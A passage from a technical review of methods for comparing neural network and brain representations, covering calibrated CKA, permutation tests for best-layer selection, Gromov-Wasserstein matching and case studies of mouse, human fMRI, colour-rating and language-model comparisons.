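Most studies report the highest score among many layers. If each of 12 layers unrelated to the brain data had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass 46% of the time. Neighbouring layers respond similarly, so the real probability is lower, but it still grows with the number of layers.

To account for choosing the best-scoring layer, a researcher can shuffle the order of the images in the brain data, score every layer against the shuffled data and keep the highest score. Repeating this gives a distribution of best scores to compare with the real best score. All layers need the same random order within a shuffle because they respond to the same images, so their chance scores are correlated. If the researcher also chose the best brain region or time window, each shuffle has to repeat that selection.

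```
def best_layer_test(layers, Y, shuffles=999):
    rng, n = np.random.default_rng(0), len(Y)
    def best(order):
        return max(corrected_cka(X, Y[order]) for X in layers)
    real = best(np.arange(n))
    null = np.array([best(rng.permutation(n)) for _ in range(shuffles)])
    return real, (1 + (null >= real).sum()) / (shuffles + 1)
```

Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers each. The highest naive CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating every pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation, but calibrating the maximum removed it. One could also choose the layer on half of the stimuli and test it on the other half, though each step would then have a smaller sample.

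### What to shuffle for the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Shuffling the stimulus labels can't test the GW distance against chance, because the search already covers every matching of the stimuli. Shuffling the labels in one system only reorders the columns of the best coupling. The distance stays the same, apart from small differences if the solver stops at a different solution.

The matching rate depends on the labels, so a researcher can test it without a new search by keeping the coupling, shuffling the labels and counting the matches again. If the coupling is one-to-one, shuffling gives one correct match on average, and four or more 2% of the time. This holds for almost any number of stimuli, so four correct matches are significant both for 93 colours (a matching rate of 4.3%) and for 1,854 objects (0.2%). If the researcher used the labels to pick the best of 500 couplings, each shuffle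 should apply one new labelling to all 500 and keep the highest rate.

There seems to be no standard chance level for the distance itself. A suitable one would preserve what lowers the distance for uninteresting reasons, above all the dimensionality, and destroy the particular shape. One way is to replace the brain's responses with a random cloud of points that has the same variance along each principal component:

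```
def random_cloud(X, rng):
    s = np.linalg.svd(X - X.mean(axis=0), compute_uv=False)
    Z = rng.standard_normal((len(X), len(s)))
    Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(Z - Z.mean(axis=0))
    return Q * s
```

Each cloud then needs its own distance table and search, with the same rescaling and number of starts as for the real data. If the real distance is lower than nearly all the distances for random clouds, the two systems share more than their dimensionality. They may still share only something general, such as having a few tight clusters, which random clouds lack. The matching rate shows whether the clusters contain the same stimuli.

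### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Gröger and colleagues tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on 204 pairs of language and vision models, repeating the search for the best-matching layers in every shuffle. The table shows the drop for naive CKA alongside the results for other measures. Each number is the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

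| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naive CKA, linear kernel | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Naive CKA, RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Stimulus-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last two measures count how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 10 neighbours among 1,023 other images, the overlap expected by chance is about 1% regardless of layer width, so calibration removes little.

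All 204 pairs were significantly similar on both kinds of measure, so the models do share structure. But there was now weaker evidence that their overall geometry becomes more alike as models improve. The trend towards shared neighbours remained, and it also appeared between language models and the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim that models converge towards shared neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

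The drop for stimulus-corrected CKA is hard to explain. That measure already removes the effect of wide layers, so the drop would have to come from the search over layers. But for 1,024 images, the shuffled scores of any one pair of layers have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so searching over layers can raise the score only slightly by chance. For linear naive CKA, 0.45 is still a moderate trend.

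Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models agree on which images are neighbours but not on how close they are. They base this on CKA scores with a very narrow RBF kernel, which fell to chance level after calibration. This evidence is weaker because such a narrow kernel makes almost every similarity between two different images close to zero, leaving little to compare.

### Similarity that was already in the images

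Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar responses in almost any system. The resulting agreement between two systems is real, so it passes the shuffling test, but it is weak evidence of what either system has learned.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to every weight of a trained ResNet18. In the first layer, the CKA between these two networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar images. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, also found that the early layers of a normally trained network had a high CKA with those of both an untrained network and one that had memorised random labels, although the networks' filters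 looked completely different.

Cui and colleagues correct for this by computing a kernel matrix K₀ from the pixels and subtracting from each system's kernel matrix the multiple of K₀ that fits it best. They then set negative eigenvalues to zero, which makes the result a valid kernel again, and compute CKA. This lowered the random networks' score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, reversing their order. Both scores come from naive CKA on only 20 images, so chance agreement may account for part of them.

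A larger test used 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs of trained ones. The correction raised the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random pairs from 24% to 50%, averaged over the layers. In the later layers, CKA could not separate trained pairs from random ones with or without the correction. In another test, the correction barely improved how well CKA between networks tracked their accuracy on distorted images (the rank correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145).

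With stimulus-corrected CKA, the subtraction takes one line, because the score is a cosine and doesn't need a valid kernel. If a and b are the scores of the network and the brain with the pixels, and c is their score with each other, the adjusted score is

(c − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For example, a score of 0.30 falls to 0.13 if the network scores 0.50 with the pixels and the brain scores 0.40.

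Cui and colleagues warn against removing the effect of input similarity in some neuroscience applications. Early visual cortex responds to edges and contrast, for example, and a good model of it should too. The adjusted score therefore supplements the ordinary one. An untrained network of the same architecture is a useful second control because it includes the effect of the architecture alone on the images.

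### When a few stimuli decide the score

Davari and colleagues take two copies of one response matrix and, in the second copy, move some of the stimuli the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the naive CKA between the copies approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √γ,

where ρ is the share of stimuli that stayed in place, m is their mean response in the original, s is the average squared length of a response (both after centering), and γ is the effective dimensionality of the original. After a large move, the second kernel matrix contains almost nothing but the difference between moved and unmoved stimuli. CKA then measures only how well the original separates those two groups.

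If the moved stimuli are chosen at random, the limit averages √γ/(P − 1). With 300 stimuli and γ = 30, the average is 0.018, whether half the stimuli move or only one.

Such a move may have no effect on a later layer, because a readout that ignores the direction of the move works exactly as before. Davari and colleagues showed this in the last hidden layer of an image classifier by moving a subset of 10,000 images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved versions dropped to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

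They also retrained a network to produce a table of their choosing for the CKA scores between its layers, while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike, or draw a picture in the table, such as a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and between 85.3% and 85.7% in the networks retrained to produce drawings. When they examined one retrained network, they found that the training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

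Nobody manipulates a brain recording in this way, but a head movement during one fMRI trial can produce an outlier by accident. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problem. The stimulus correction reduces an outlier's effect because moving one stimulus changes its similarity to itself by the square of the distance, and the correction discards that entry. The table shows approximate scores between a response matrix and a copy with one outlier, for 300 stimuli and 30 equally strong dimensions.

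| Size of the move, relative to a typical response | Naive CKA | Stimulus-corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The correction doesn't help when a whole group moves, because the similarities between different members of the group also change. A simple check is to recompute the score leaving out each stimulus in turn, and then each category. If one omission changes the score a lot, the reason is usually visible in the kernel matrix.

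Noise that is irrelevant to the task can also hide shared structure. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong noise to one of two otherwise identical k-dimensional representations. With P stimuli, naive CKA then falls to at most about √(k/P), which is 0.18 for 10 dimensions and 300 stimuli. This is consistent with the earlier result that noise in a language model's responses raised naive CKA, because strong noise moves the naive score towards its shuffled level, whether the score starts above or below it.

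### A high score without the relevant information

Outliers can make CKA too low. CKA can also be high when a model lacks something important. Cloos, Li and colleagues tested this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* with five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise a chosen similarity score between these artificial data and the recordings. As they did this, they measured how well a classifier could read information about the task from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots.

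In recordings from the frontal eye field, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 while the classifier still did worse on them than on the real recordings. Regression without a penalty or held-out data had the same problem. No single value counted as a good score. For one dataset, the score at which most of the task information appeared ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

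The cause is the weight that CKA gives to strong components. If noise of equal variance replaces principal component k, CKA with the original falls to about

1 − λ(k)² / Σ λ(i)²,

where λ(i) is the variance of component i. The similarity score that belongs to the Bures distance falls to about 1 − λ(k)/Σ λ(i). Suppose three components carry 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance. Losing the third leaves a CKA of 0.98 and a Bures score of 0.90. If the third component is the one that tells the animal what to do, a CKA of 0.98 hides a serious failure.

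*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, had already shown that removing weak components from trained networks hardly changed CKA, even when the removal made the correct answers much harder to read out. Cloos and colleagues add that, on the recordings they tested, a high score after the best rotation guarantees a high CKA, but not the reverse.

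Optimised noise shows what is possible, not what trained networks usually do. It still justifies checking that the variables the animal needs can be read from the model as well as from the brain, and recomputing the score after removing the strongest component from both systems. If little of the score remains, the two systems may share only one broad distinction, such as animate versus inanimate.

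### Putting a network in the brain's place

No one knows which model of a brain is right, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used a known network in place of the brain. Each of six architectures (three convolutional networks, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer) was the target in turn, and all six were candidates. The matching candidate usually had the same architecture and training images as the target but different random starting weights. The tests used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and 3,000 units from each target layer, with no noise.

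Regression usually identified the right architecture, but it failed for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. It sometimes misidentified ResNet18 as CORnet-S, which would lead a neuroscientist to infer recurrent connections that don't exist. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target tested.

The correct network's CKA score was sometimes only slightly higher than the others'. Other networks scored nearly as high as the correct Mixer, even though its weights were identical to the target's. When Han and colleagues used all of the target's units instead of 3,000, the correct candidates scored clearly higher than the rest. This fits the later finding that unrecorded neurons lower CKA, which the neuron correction now addresses.

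The choice of images mattered as well. Han and colleagues measured how far the right candidate stood out with the index

(score of the right candidate − mean score of the others) / (sum of the two).

It was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers, and it rose with depth. They recommend using more natural images. However, the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000. With 135 images, naive CKA is high for almost any pair of wide layers and regression has little data to fit, so the small number of images may explain part of the difference.

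A target's broad design, such as convolution or attention, was harder to recover than its exact architecture. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three target networks, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two classes' CKA scores didn't differ significantly in one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16, and they overlapped in most layers. So if one transformer scores closer to the brain than one convolutional network, researchers can't attribute the difference to attention.

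These were ideal conditions, and in the main test the correct answer was always among the candidates. No existing network is a copy of visual cortex, so a real comparison is harder. Anyone can adapt the test to a planned study by replacing the brain with a network, using as many units and images as the study will have, and adding realistic noise. If the analysis can't identify that network, it is unlikely to identify the best model of the brain.

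A test with a known answer has to suit the question being asked. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) relabels a set of discrete outputs one to one, which loses no information. Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, stays the same, but linear CKA drops sharply because relabelling changes the distances between outputs. CKA is designed to be sensitive to those distances, so it would be the wrong tool for asking whether two systems contain the same information.

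Acosta, Conwell and colleagues tested similarity measures against a known answer in real brains, the anatomy of the cortex. First-order measures, which compare responses directly instead of through tables of similarities, gave the most consistent results across people. CKA compares such tables, so this is a reason not to rely on it alone to tell brain regions apart. However, a measure that recovers anatomy well may not be the best one for ranking models.

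### Training a network to raise its score

If CKA captures something useful about a brain, training a network to raise its CKA with that brain should improve the network in other ways. To test this, Dapello and colleagues (2023) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques and trained networks to recognise objects while also raising their CKA with the recordings. The networks became more similar to animals whose recordings were not used in training. Networks with more similar representations also made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. The gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the recordings.

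The evidence here comes from the tests with the new animals, the human errors and the attacks. The rise in CKA on the training data would prove little by itself, since Cloos and colleagues could raise CKA by adjusting noise and Davari and colleagues could raise it by moving part of a class. The gains in the tests show that the kernel matrix of a monkey's visual cortex contains information that a network can use. They don't show that CKA is a better target than another measure, or that a network with a higher CKA is always more robust. A network trained in the same way on recordings with shuffled image labels is also needed to show that the gains come from the monkey's geometry rather than the extra constraint on training.

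## What Gromov-Wasserstein matching has found in brains, people and models

Most neuroscience studies that use GW compare brains with brains, or networks with people's judgments, and few compare a network directly with brain recordings. The existing studies still help plan such a comparison, because they show how similar two systems must be for GW to match their stimuli correctly without labels.

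### Two groups of mice, two groups of people

The largest test on brain data is by Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*. Their mouse data come from the Allen Brain Observatory, where 32 mice saw each of 118 photographs of natural scenes 50 times while probes recorded single neurons. Each mouse contributed only about 60 neurons per area, so the researchers split the mice at random into two groups of 16 and treated each group's neurons as one animal's. They computed cosine distances between the averaged responses, ran the search with 100 values of ε, and repeated the analysis for 10 random splits.

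Comparing the same area in both groups gave top-1 matching rates between 47.4% and 100% for six areas of visual cortex. The rate was 93.6% in the primary visual area (VISp), which corresponds to V1 in people. Chance is 0.85%. The study also used RSA with a rank correlation.

| Areas compared between the two groups | RSA correlation | Top-1 matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| VISam with VISal (two higher visual areas) | 0.77 | 89.4% |
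| VISl (a higher visual area) with itself | about 0.7 | 47.4% |
| VISp with VISl | 0.53 | 2.2% |
| Visual thalamus with itself | about 0.4 | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus (CA1) with itself | about 0 | 0.8% |

Under RSA, similarity to the higher visual areas falls gradually from the primary area (VISp) to the thalamus, following the known hierarchy of the mouse visual system. Matching separates the areas much more sharply. VISp matches itself in other mice almost perfectly but matches every other area at only 0% to 3%, so its detailed geometry is both reproducible and distinctive, which is not apparent from the RSA correlation of 0.53.

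The human data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw the same 515 scenes three times in a high-field fMRI scanner. Takeda and colleagues compared two groups of four people, again over 10 random splits. The last column below is calculated from the two before it and shows the share of wrongly matched scenes that were still matched to a scene in the right category.

| Region | Top-1 matching rate | Category matching rate | Wrong matches in the right category |
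|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 21% | 37% | 20% |
| V2 | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| V3 | 7.2% | 29% | 23% |
| Ventral temporal cortex, posterior | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| Ventral temporal cortex, anterior | 11% | 42% | 35% |
| Occipital place area | 4.8% | 30% | 26% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% | 30% |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% | about 19% |

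Gromov-Wasserstein matching identifies twice as many scenes from V1 as from ventral temporal cortex. But when it picks the wrong scene, that scene is in the right category a third of the time for ventral temporal cortex and hardly more often than chance for V1. This fits the usual view that V1 represents local visual detail while ventral temporal cortex represents what kind of thing is in view. A single RSA correlation for each region doesn't separate agreement on individual scenes from agreement on categories.

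The human rates are lower than the mouse rates, which Takeda and colleagues attribute to fMRI being noisier and to pooling 4 people instead of 16 animals. The human data also included only 3 presentations of each scene to average, compared with 50 for the mice, and each scene had 514 possible wrong matches instead of 117.

RSA was more useful for comparing human regions. It clearly put V1, V2 and V3 in one group and the higher regions in another, while all the top-1 rates were too close to chance to show any pattern. Takeda and colleagues don't present GW as better than RSA, and these results support using both.

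### Why matching can fail when the correlation is high

A correlation between distance tables depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between animals and vehicles. Matching single stimuli depends on small differences within those groups. Here is an invented example:

| Pair | Network distance | Brain distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car–truck | 2 | 2 |
| Cat–car | 5 | 6 |
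| Cat–truck | 6 | 5 |
| Dog–car | 6 | 5 |
| Dog–truck | 5 | 6 |

The correlation under the true labels is 0.91, but swapping the cat and the dog makes all six distances agree exactly, so the search returns the swapped matching. The category matching rate is then 100% and the top-1 rate is 50%. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of tables that all correlated at about 0.7, but whose matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance.

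Matching also fails when the correlation between the two distance tables is too low for the number of stimuli. P stimuli can be matched in P! ways, so many that some wrong matching will fit well by luck. If the distances in both tables were independent random numbers, the best matching would reach a correlation of roughly 2√(ln P!)/P.

| Stimuli | Best correlation by luck |
|---|---|
| 93 | 0.39 |
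| 118 | 0.36 |
| 515 | 0.20 |
| 1,854 | 0.12 |

The true matching has to fit better than this value to be found. Real distances are not independent, which can often let wrong matchings fit even better, so beating these numbers may not be enough.

The thalamus can't be matched across mice, which Takeda and colleagues find puzzling because it provides much of the input to VISp, which can be matched. This seems less surprising given that the thalamus's correlation of about 0.4 is barely above what chance could produce with 118 scenes. The failure therefore adds little information beyond the low correlation, which could itself come from noisy responses or too few neurons. One could check this by discarding neurons from VISp until its correlation also falls to 0.4, then seeing whether its matching fails too. The correlation between VISp and VISl is 0.53, well above the chance level, so their failure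 to match is better evidence of a real difference in geometry.

The matching rate is also unstable near the threshold where matching starts to work. For VISl, it varied widely between random splits of the mice while the correlation stayed near 0.7. Below the threshold, the matching rate is at chance, and only the correlation can still distinguish a weak similarity from none. Takeda and colleagues suggest counting a stimulus as matched if its true partner is among the k strongest matches. This gives a smoother measure, but only if ε is large enough to spread each stimulus's weight over several partners.

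### Matching one person to another

All of these rates are for groups. Takeda and colleagues found the results for single mice and single people statistically unreliable, so their study doesn't establish that any two individuals share a geometry.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) matched the same 515 scenes between individual people, using about 85,000 voxels per person from across visual cortex instead of one region at a time. With the fMRI responses reduced to their principal components, GW paired only 1.1% of scenes correctly, again despite a moderate correlation between two people's distance tables (0.39 on average).

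They then trained a separate encoder for each person to remove noise, using only that person's responses to images outside the 515 and no neural network features. The encoder gives more weight to voxels that respond consistently when an image is repeated, and it reduces each response to 128 numbers that are similar for repeats of one image and different for other images. With these encoded responses, the correlation rose to 0.64 and GW paired 46.5% of scenes correctly.

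Individual matching is therefore possible in good data, and noise was probably a large part of why it failed before. Everyone's encoder had the same design and training objective, which may also have added some of the similarity. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated this contribution from the brain's own geometry.

Even with the encoders, GW often failed badly. The right scene ranked 81st out of 515 on average, although it came first almost half the time. Another method learned a rotation from one person's responses to another's, using thousands of images that the two people didn't share. It put the right scene first 78% of the time, with an average rank of 2.7. The encoded responses therefore contained enough shared structure for good matching, so GW's worse results came from using only 515 scenes, from the search, or from the GW objective itself.

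### Networks and people's judgments of objects

Takahashi and colleagues compared 27 image networks with people's judgments of 1,854 objects. The judgments come from THINGS, the collection that also supplied the fMRI and MEG data in earlier comparisons. In each of 4.7 million trials, a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. If people shown a violin and a cello rarely pick either as the odd one out, whatever the third object is, the two must seem similar.

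The networks differed in how they had been trained:

- Six supervised networks learned to assign category labels to images.
- Five self-supervised networks learned from images alone. Four of them learned by contrastive methods, which reward similar responses to altered versions of the same image, and the fifth learned to fill in hidden patches.
- Five networks had self-supervised training followed by training on labels.
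- Eight CLIP networks learned to match images with their captions.
- Three were untrained.

RSA barely separated the trained groups. Correlations with the human judgments were around 0.4 for the supervised and contrastive networks, 0.45 for most of those with both kinds of training, and 0.5 for CLIP. Matching separated them much more:

| | CLIP | Trained on labels | Images only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
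| Top-1 rate, lowest GW value | About 20% in three networks | About 10% in a few networks | At chance | 0.06% |
| Top-1 rate, best of 500 couplings | Around 10% or more in most | Around 10% in most | At most 1.5% | 0.27% |
| Category rate, lowest GW value | About 50% in the same three | Above 40% in a few | At chance | 14.3% |
| Category rate, best of 500 couplings | Above 40% in most | Above 40% in most | About 25% if contrastive | 16.6% |

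The best CLIP network matched 486 of the 1,854 objects (26.2%). When the researchers chose one of the 500 couplings by its GW value, most of the other CLIP and label-trained networks performed near chance, although some of the 500 were much more accurate. The 20% figure is therefore a best-case result for CLIP.

At the lowest GW value, image-only networks failed to match people's categories or single objects, and the 25% comes from couplings chosen with the labels. These matching results are weaker than the study's frequent summary, that image-only networks match people's categories but not single objects. A separate clustering analysis, which didn't use GW, gives better evidence for categories. It found that contrastive networks group objects into human-like categories nearly as well as supervised ones.

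A network can group objects as people do and still fail at category matching if it arranges the groups differently. Suppose people and a network both form separate clusters for animals, food and tools. If people place food nearer to animals and the network places it nearer to tools, GW may match one system's animals to the other's tools. Matching single objects is harder because the arrangement inside each cluster must also be similar.

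The best image-only network matched 1.46% of single objects, or about 27. The best of 500 random couplings would match about 5, so the agreement is very small but probably better than chance.

### Does language make the difference?

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is critical for representing single objects as people do. They say they couldn't control for training data or architecture, so differences in either could also explain the result.

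The amount of data alone can't explain the result, because SEER, an image-only network trained on a billion images, reached only 1.46%. The study also includes a fairly well controlled comparison of four networks, each tested with image-only training and with further training on labels for the same set of images. In two of the four, the labels raised the top-1 rate from chance to about 10%, a rise that neither the architecture nor the choice of images can explain.

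A supervised network receives each label as a category number, such as 889, and not as a word like "violin". It learns only that the images in a category belong together and that the differences between them don't matter. People's grouping of the images may be what helps, whether or not it comes in words. CLIP, which does train on sentences, has a further advantage over label-trained networks, but it also trained on different and usually much larger sets of images, so that part of the gap remains unexplained.

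The human task may also favour networks trained with labels or captions. Picking the odd one out of three different objects encourages people to think about what the objects are, as Takahashi and colleagues point out, and much less about how the photographs look. This analysis also used only one photograph per object, and an image-only network may respond strongly to the background or viewing angle, which people ignore in this task. THINGS has about 14 photographs per object, so averaging a network's responses over all of them would show how much these details matter.

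Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align*, used GW to compare people's visual judgments with their verbal descriptions. The two agreed on broad categories but not on individual stimuli. This further complicates the language explanation, because describing something in words can evidently lose the detail that language is supposed to supply.

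The emphasis has also changed. In the title of a 2024 workshop paper that Takeda and colleagues cite, the same four researchers credited self-supervised learning with making networks alignable to human behaviour. The conclusion may therefore depend on which networks are compared. A cleaner test would train one architecture on the same images in three ways: with captions, with numbered categories, and with neither. For now, the study supports the claim that information from people about what is in an image brings a network closer to human judgments of single objects, but it doesn't show that the information has to be linguistic.

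### Colours

In the 2024 colour study by Kawakita and colleagues, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness rated the difference between pairs of colours, drawn from a set of 93, on a scale from 0 to 7. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, were given the same scale, with each colour described by its hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. The researchers also computed distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. Distances in LAB are meant to reflect how different two colours look to people.

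| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Top-1 matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours and LAB only 4, though their correlations with the human ratings differ by 0.06. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but matched more colours. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the language models weren't simply computing distances in one of these colour spaces. A version of GPT-4 that took patches of colour as input instead of hex codes did slightly less well but gave a broadly similar result.

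The rating scale may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and LAB. Stretching the distances without changing their order doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it does affect GW, which compares the distances themselves. People give similar high ratings to many pairs of very different colours, whereas distances in RGB keep growing. GPT-4 used the same 0-to-7 scale and verbal labels as the people, so its ratings could bunch together in the same way. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 used it too and matched only 11 colours. Replacing the distances in both tables with their ranks before matching would show how much the scale contributes.

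The result also concerns the ratings GPT-4 writes, not its internal activity, which the researchers couldn't access. Its training text was probably mostly English, and the human participants were from an English-speaking region. Kawakita and colleagues note that this shared background may have helped the match. Both language models are long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

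The 2025 study by Kawakita and colleagues uses the same human ratings to compare people with one another. They formed groups of 128 people and matched them in 20 random pairings of each kind:

| Groups compared | Correlation, one example | Top-1 matching rate | True partner in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
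| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |

The colour-blind groups match each other as well as the typical groups do, so inconsistent ratings don't explain why colour-blind groups fail to match typical ones. The likely cause is that people with red-green colour blindness rate greens and reds as similar, which changes those colours' positions but leaves much of the overall similarity structure intact.

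GPT-4 matched people at 91.4%, while two groups of people with typical vision matched each other at only 51%, mostly because the comparison between groups used less data. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so a group of 128 provides fewer than 5 ratings per pair. The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 people, or up to 16 ratings per pair. The 51% therefore isn't an upper limit for a model. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, nearly the full set of pairs.

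Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience, and they use the language models to explain why. GPT-4's ratings closely match people's, but that alone is no reason to think it experiences colour. Some coverage went further and took the work as evidence that people have the same experience of colour, a reading that IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* rejects.

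### Stimuli without partners, and neurons as points

GW is most useful when two sets of stimuli have no known pairing, because RSA and CKA can't be computed in that case. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (2026) compares people's emotion ratings of faces with their ratings of phrases, where no face corresponds to any particular phrase. It also offers a way to test the distance against chance. Each face is rated for how pleasant and how intense its emotion is, and the test shuffles the two sets of ratings separately. This changes the shape of the data, whereas shuffling whole faces would not. *Bridging subjective and neural state transitions in the rubber hand illusion* (2026) uses GW to match states of brain activity, measured with scalp electrodes, to the states people described in interviews.

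GW matching can also treat neurons, rather than stimuli, as the points, so that two neurons are close together if they respond similarly across the stimuli. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training term that made each unit specialise in one digit. Linear readouts and CKA barely detect this kind of change, as the earlier discussion of rotations would suggest. CKA was 0.976 with or without the extra term, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, but a GW similarity between the arrangements of units fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on blurred digits (28% instead of 32%).

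Part of the fall in GW similarity was to be expected, since the extra term directly changed how the units cluster. The difference on blurred digits is better evidence that the arrangement matters. Bertram and colleagues also compared subsets of neurons with the full population in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, but they did not compare these recordings with a model.

### Comparing a network directly with recordings

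Parra computes the GW distance between language-model layers and individual people's fMRI responses. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also compares models with brains, but it uses ordinary optimal transport. It matches model units to voxels by their responses to the same stimuli, so it needs stimulus labels, which GW does not need.

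Indirect evidence suggests that matching image networks to brains without labels would be hard. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used labelled images to fit a mapping from each network to a person's encoded fMRI responses, restricted to something close to a rotation. With the best network, the mapping ranked the right scene first 29% of the time. Rotations between two people, learned without shared images, reached 82% after the researchers made all the rotations consistent with one another. Two people's geometries therefore seem much closer to each other than a network's is to a person's, and GW would have to find the matching without the labels.

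Researchers matching a network to a brain should first match two halves of the brain data to each other. In the fMRI data of Takeda and colleagues, matching two groups of people paired only 21% of scenes correctly in V1, so a network that reached 15% would be doing well. In retrosplenial cortex, two groups of people match at close to chance, so a network's failure to match there would not be evidence that it differs from the brain.

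## Checking a published comparison of language models with fMRI

Parra applied a brain score, stimulus-corrected CKA and the GW distance to the same fMRI data, so the paper is a good test case for the checks described so far. It first appeared in October 2025 and was published in workshop proceedings in 2026. Parra concludes that correlations between language models and the brain remain after dimensionality reduction, and that CKA and the GW distance confirm them. Parra also concludes that the correlations are specific to models trained on human language and depend on the models having information about word order.

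### The study

Six people read 243 short sentences, one at a time, in an fMRI experiment that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Parra took the language regions from a standard brain atlas and kept the 10% of voxels with the most reliable responses.

The introduction mentions 19 text models, but the appendix lists 16 text models and three models trained on protein sequences. Eight of the text models are causal (they read only from left to right) and eight are bidirectional. To get one row per sentence, Parra averaged over all tokens in the causal models but used a single special token in the bidirectional ones.

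The brain score comes from ridge regression with five training and test splits. Parra repeated the analysis with the brain data reduced to 50 principal components, and with the models' positional encodings set to zero. Positional encodings are the numbers that represent each token's position in the text.

| Measure | Positional encodings intact | Positional encodings set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Brain score, best causal model (OPT-2.7B) | 0.65 | Lower in both classes of text model, by up to 0.4 |
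| Brain score, best bidirectional models | 0.46 | |
| Brain score, weakest text model | 0.23 | |
| Brain score, protein models | 0.03 or less | |
| CKA, OPT-2.7B | Rises with depth to between 0.61 and 0.87 | Falls to between 0.25 and 0.37 in layers 20 to 25 for most people |
| GW distance, OPT-2.7B | Falls with depth | Spikes in the inner layers |

### How large are the brain scores?

Parra reports the brain scores as correlations, but they are correlations divided by a noise ceiling of 0.32. The raw correlations are therefore about 0.21 for OPT-2.7B and 0.07 for the weakest text model. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the models. But if 0.32 is the ceiling for a wider set of voxels than the reliable ones Parra selected, the true ceiling for the selected voxels is higher and the scores should be lower.

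A bigger uncertainty is how Parra split the sentences into training and test sets. According to Feghhi and colleagues, the sentences form 72 passages of three or four sentences each, but Parra doesn't mention the passages. If the splits were random, about 97% of test sentences would come from the same passage as a training sentence, and slow drift in the fMRI signal would inflate the scores.

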